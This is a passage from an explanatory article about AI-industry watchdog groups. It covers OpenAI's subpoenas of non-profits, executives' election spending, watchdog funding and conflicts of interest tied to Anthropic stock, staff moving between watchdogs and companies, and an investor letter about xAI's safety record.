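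Some of the most effective criticism came from inside the company. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI but warned against tactics that would make it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI knew about the subpoenas until Calvin described them.

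OpenAI seems to have gained little from questioning the non-profits. Encode objected to handing over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. He also says a magistrate judge criticised the company's broader conduct in gathering evidence for the case. Kwon acknowledged in October 2025 that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, and wrote that "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." California's governor had signed SB 53 by then. OpenAI later won the case against Musk in the trial court. The Deep Dive's *What Elon Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit Loss Really Means* describes the outcome as depending on a deadline rather than on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

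The Midas Project kept criticizing OpenAI after the subpoenas, and accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 twice in 2026. But the subpoenas may do lasting damage by deterring its sources, because OpenAI's demand would have covered Johnston's messages with former employees about the restructuring. Anyone thinking of talking to a small watchdog now knows that a company's lawyers may ask for the conversation. A large newspaper can afford to fight such a demand, and in many places the law gives journalists some protection for their sources, but a campaign group with one employee has much less money and legal protection.

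### Money in elections

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned in the 2026 elections against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation. Watchdogs depend on legislators to turn their findings into law, so the fund threatened them indirectly. One of its targets, New York Assembly member Alex Bores, lost a congressional primary.

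*OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Brockman stopped funding the super PAC after giving it $25 million. The fund had become unpopular with voters, and about a hundred Democratic campaign workers had urged their party to refuse its money. But in a message to staff in June, Brockman said he felt terrible that the fund had become a distraction for people at OpenAI. Some employees had donated more than $200,000 to a rival fund. Colleagues who disagree with an executive and are hard to replace have a kind of influence that no watchdog has.

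### Who pays the watchdogs

The watchdogs' funding varies widely. AI Lab Watch had no funding, and the Midas Project takes no money from industry. The Future of Life Institute owes most of its wealth to a 2021 donation from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The donation was worth about $660 million, according to Politico's *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (2024). It gives the Institute unusual freedom because the Institute doesn't have to please a new donor every year.

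Much of the money that most watchdogs might apply for depends on a company they grade. Stein-Perlman estimated in 2026 that almost $100 billion was available for AI safety philanthropy at current valuations, mostly from Anthropic. The owners of this wealth include Anthropic's founders, staff and investors, many of whom care about AI safety and plan to give a lot away. The figure is rough, and Stein-Perlman mentioned that another reasonable person put it at about $40 billion. The two had not tried to reconcile their estimates.

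Even the lower figure, $40 billion, would last AI safety non-profits 40 years at their current spending of about $1 billion a year, not counting investment returns. Most of it can't be spent yet, because the owners can't freely sell their shares. Stein-Perlman expected them to be able to sell freely about six months after Anthropic's stock market listing, and he thought annual giving would have doubled to about $2 billion by then.

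This creates a conflict of interest even if no donor ever asks for a favour. If a watchdog publishes something that lowers Anthropic's value, it also shrinks the fortune that its staff and their friends hope will fund their future salaries. The staff may not think about this consciously, but they might check an accusation against Anthropic three times and one against xAI only once.

There is little sign so far that Anthropic's good ratings were bought. AI Lab Watch, which had no funding, ranked it first, as did the Future of Life Institute, which was funded by a cryptocurrency fortune. The Midas Project caught Anthropic removing commitments from its website and criticised the thin framework it wrote for SB 53. A harder test would come if a watchdog, shortly before its donors could sell their Anthropic shares, found that the company had broken the law.

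Disclosure would help, but the usual statements are too vague. A group that takes no industry money might still accept a gift from a former Anthropic employee who has sold some shares, or from a foundation that such people fund. Watchdogs could publish the percentage of their budget that comes from people who hold, or have recently sold, stock in a company they grade. The same rule should apply to Stein-Perlman, who now advises donors.

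### Moving between watchdogs and companies

Companies can also weaken a watchdog by hiring its staff. The clearest case is Klyman, who moved to Google after working on two ratings of AI companies. The METR team member who had an offer from Anthropic declined it, and Stein-Perlman did not leave AI Lab Watch for a lab. These few cases don't show that companies are hiring away most of the watchdogs' staff, but the watchdogs are so small that losing one person can end a project.

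People also move the other way. Adler and Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, founded Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit that tries to improve frontier companies' safety practices and relies on private donations. They left with knowledge that career outsiders lack, although it will go out of date as the companies change.

The new group has tried raising safety as a concern for investors, a tactic that Chatterji and Toffel's results would support. Investors, unlike most readers of a safety grade, can refuse to buy a company's shares. When Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had bought xAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public, the group co-wrote a letter about it that the Midas Project and Encode also signed. According to WIRED, the letter argued that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors see the combined company.
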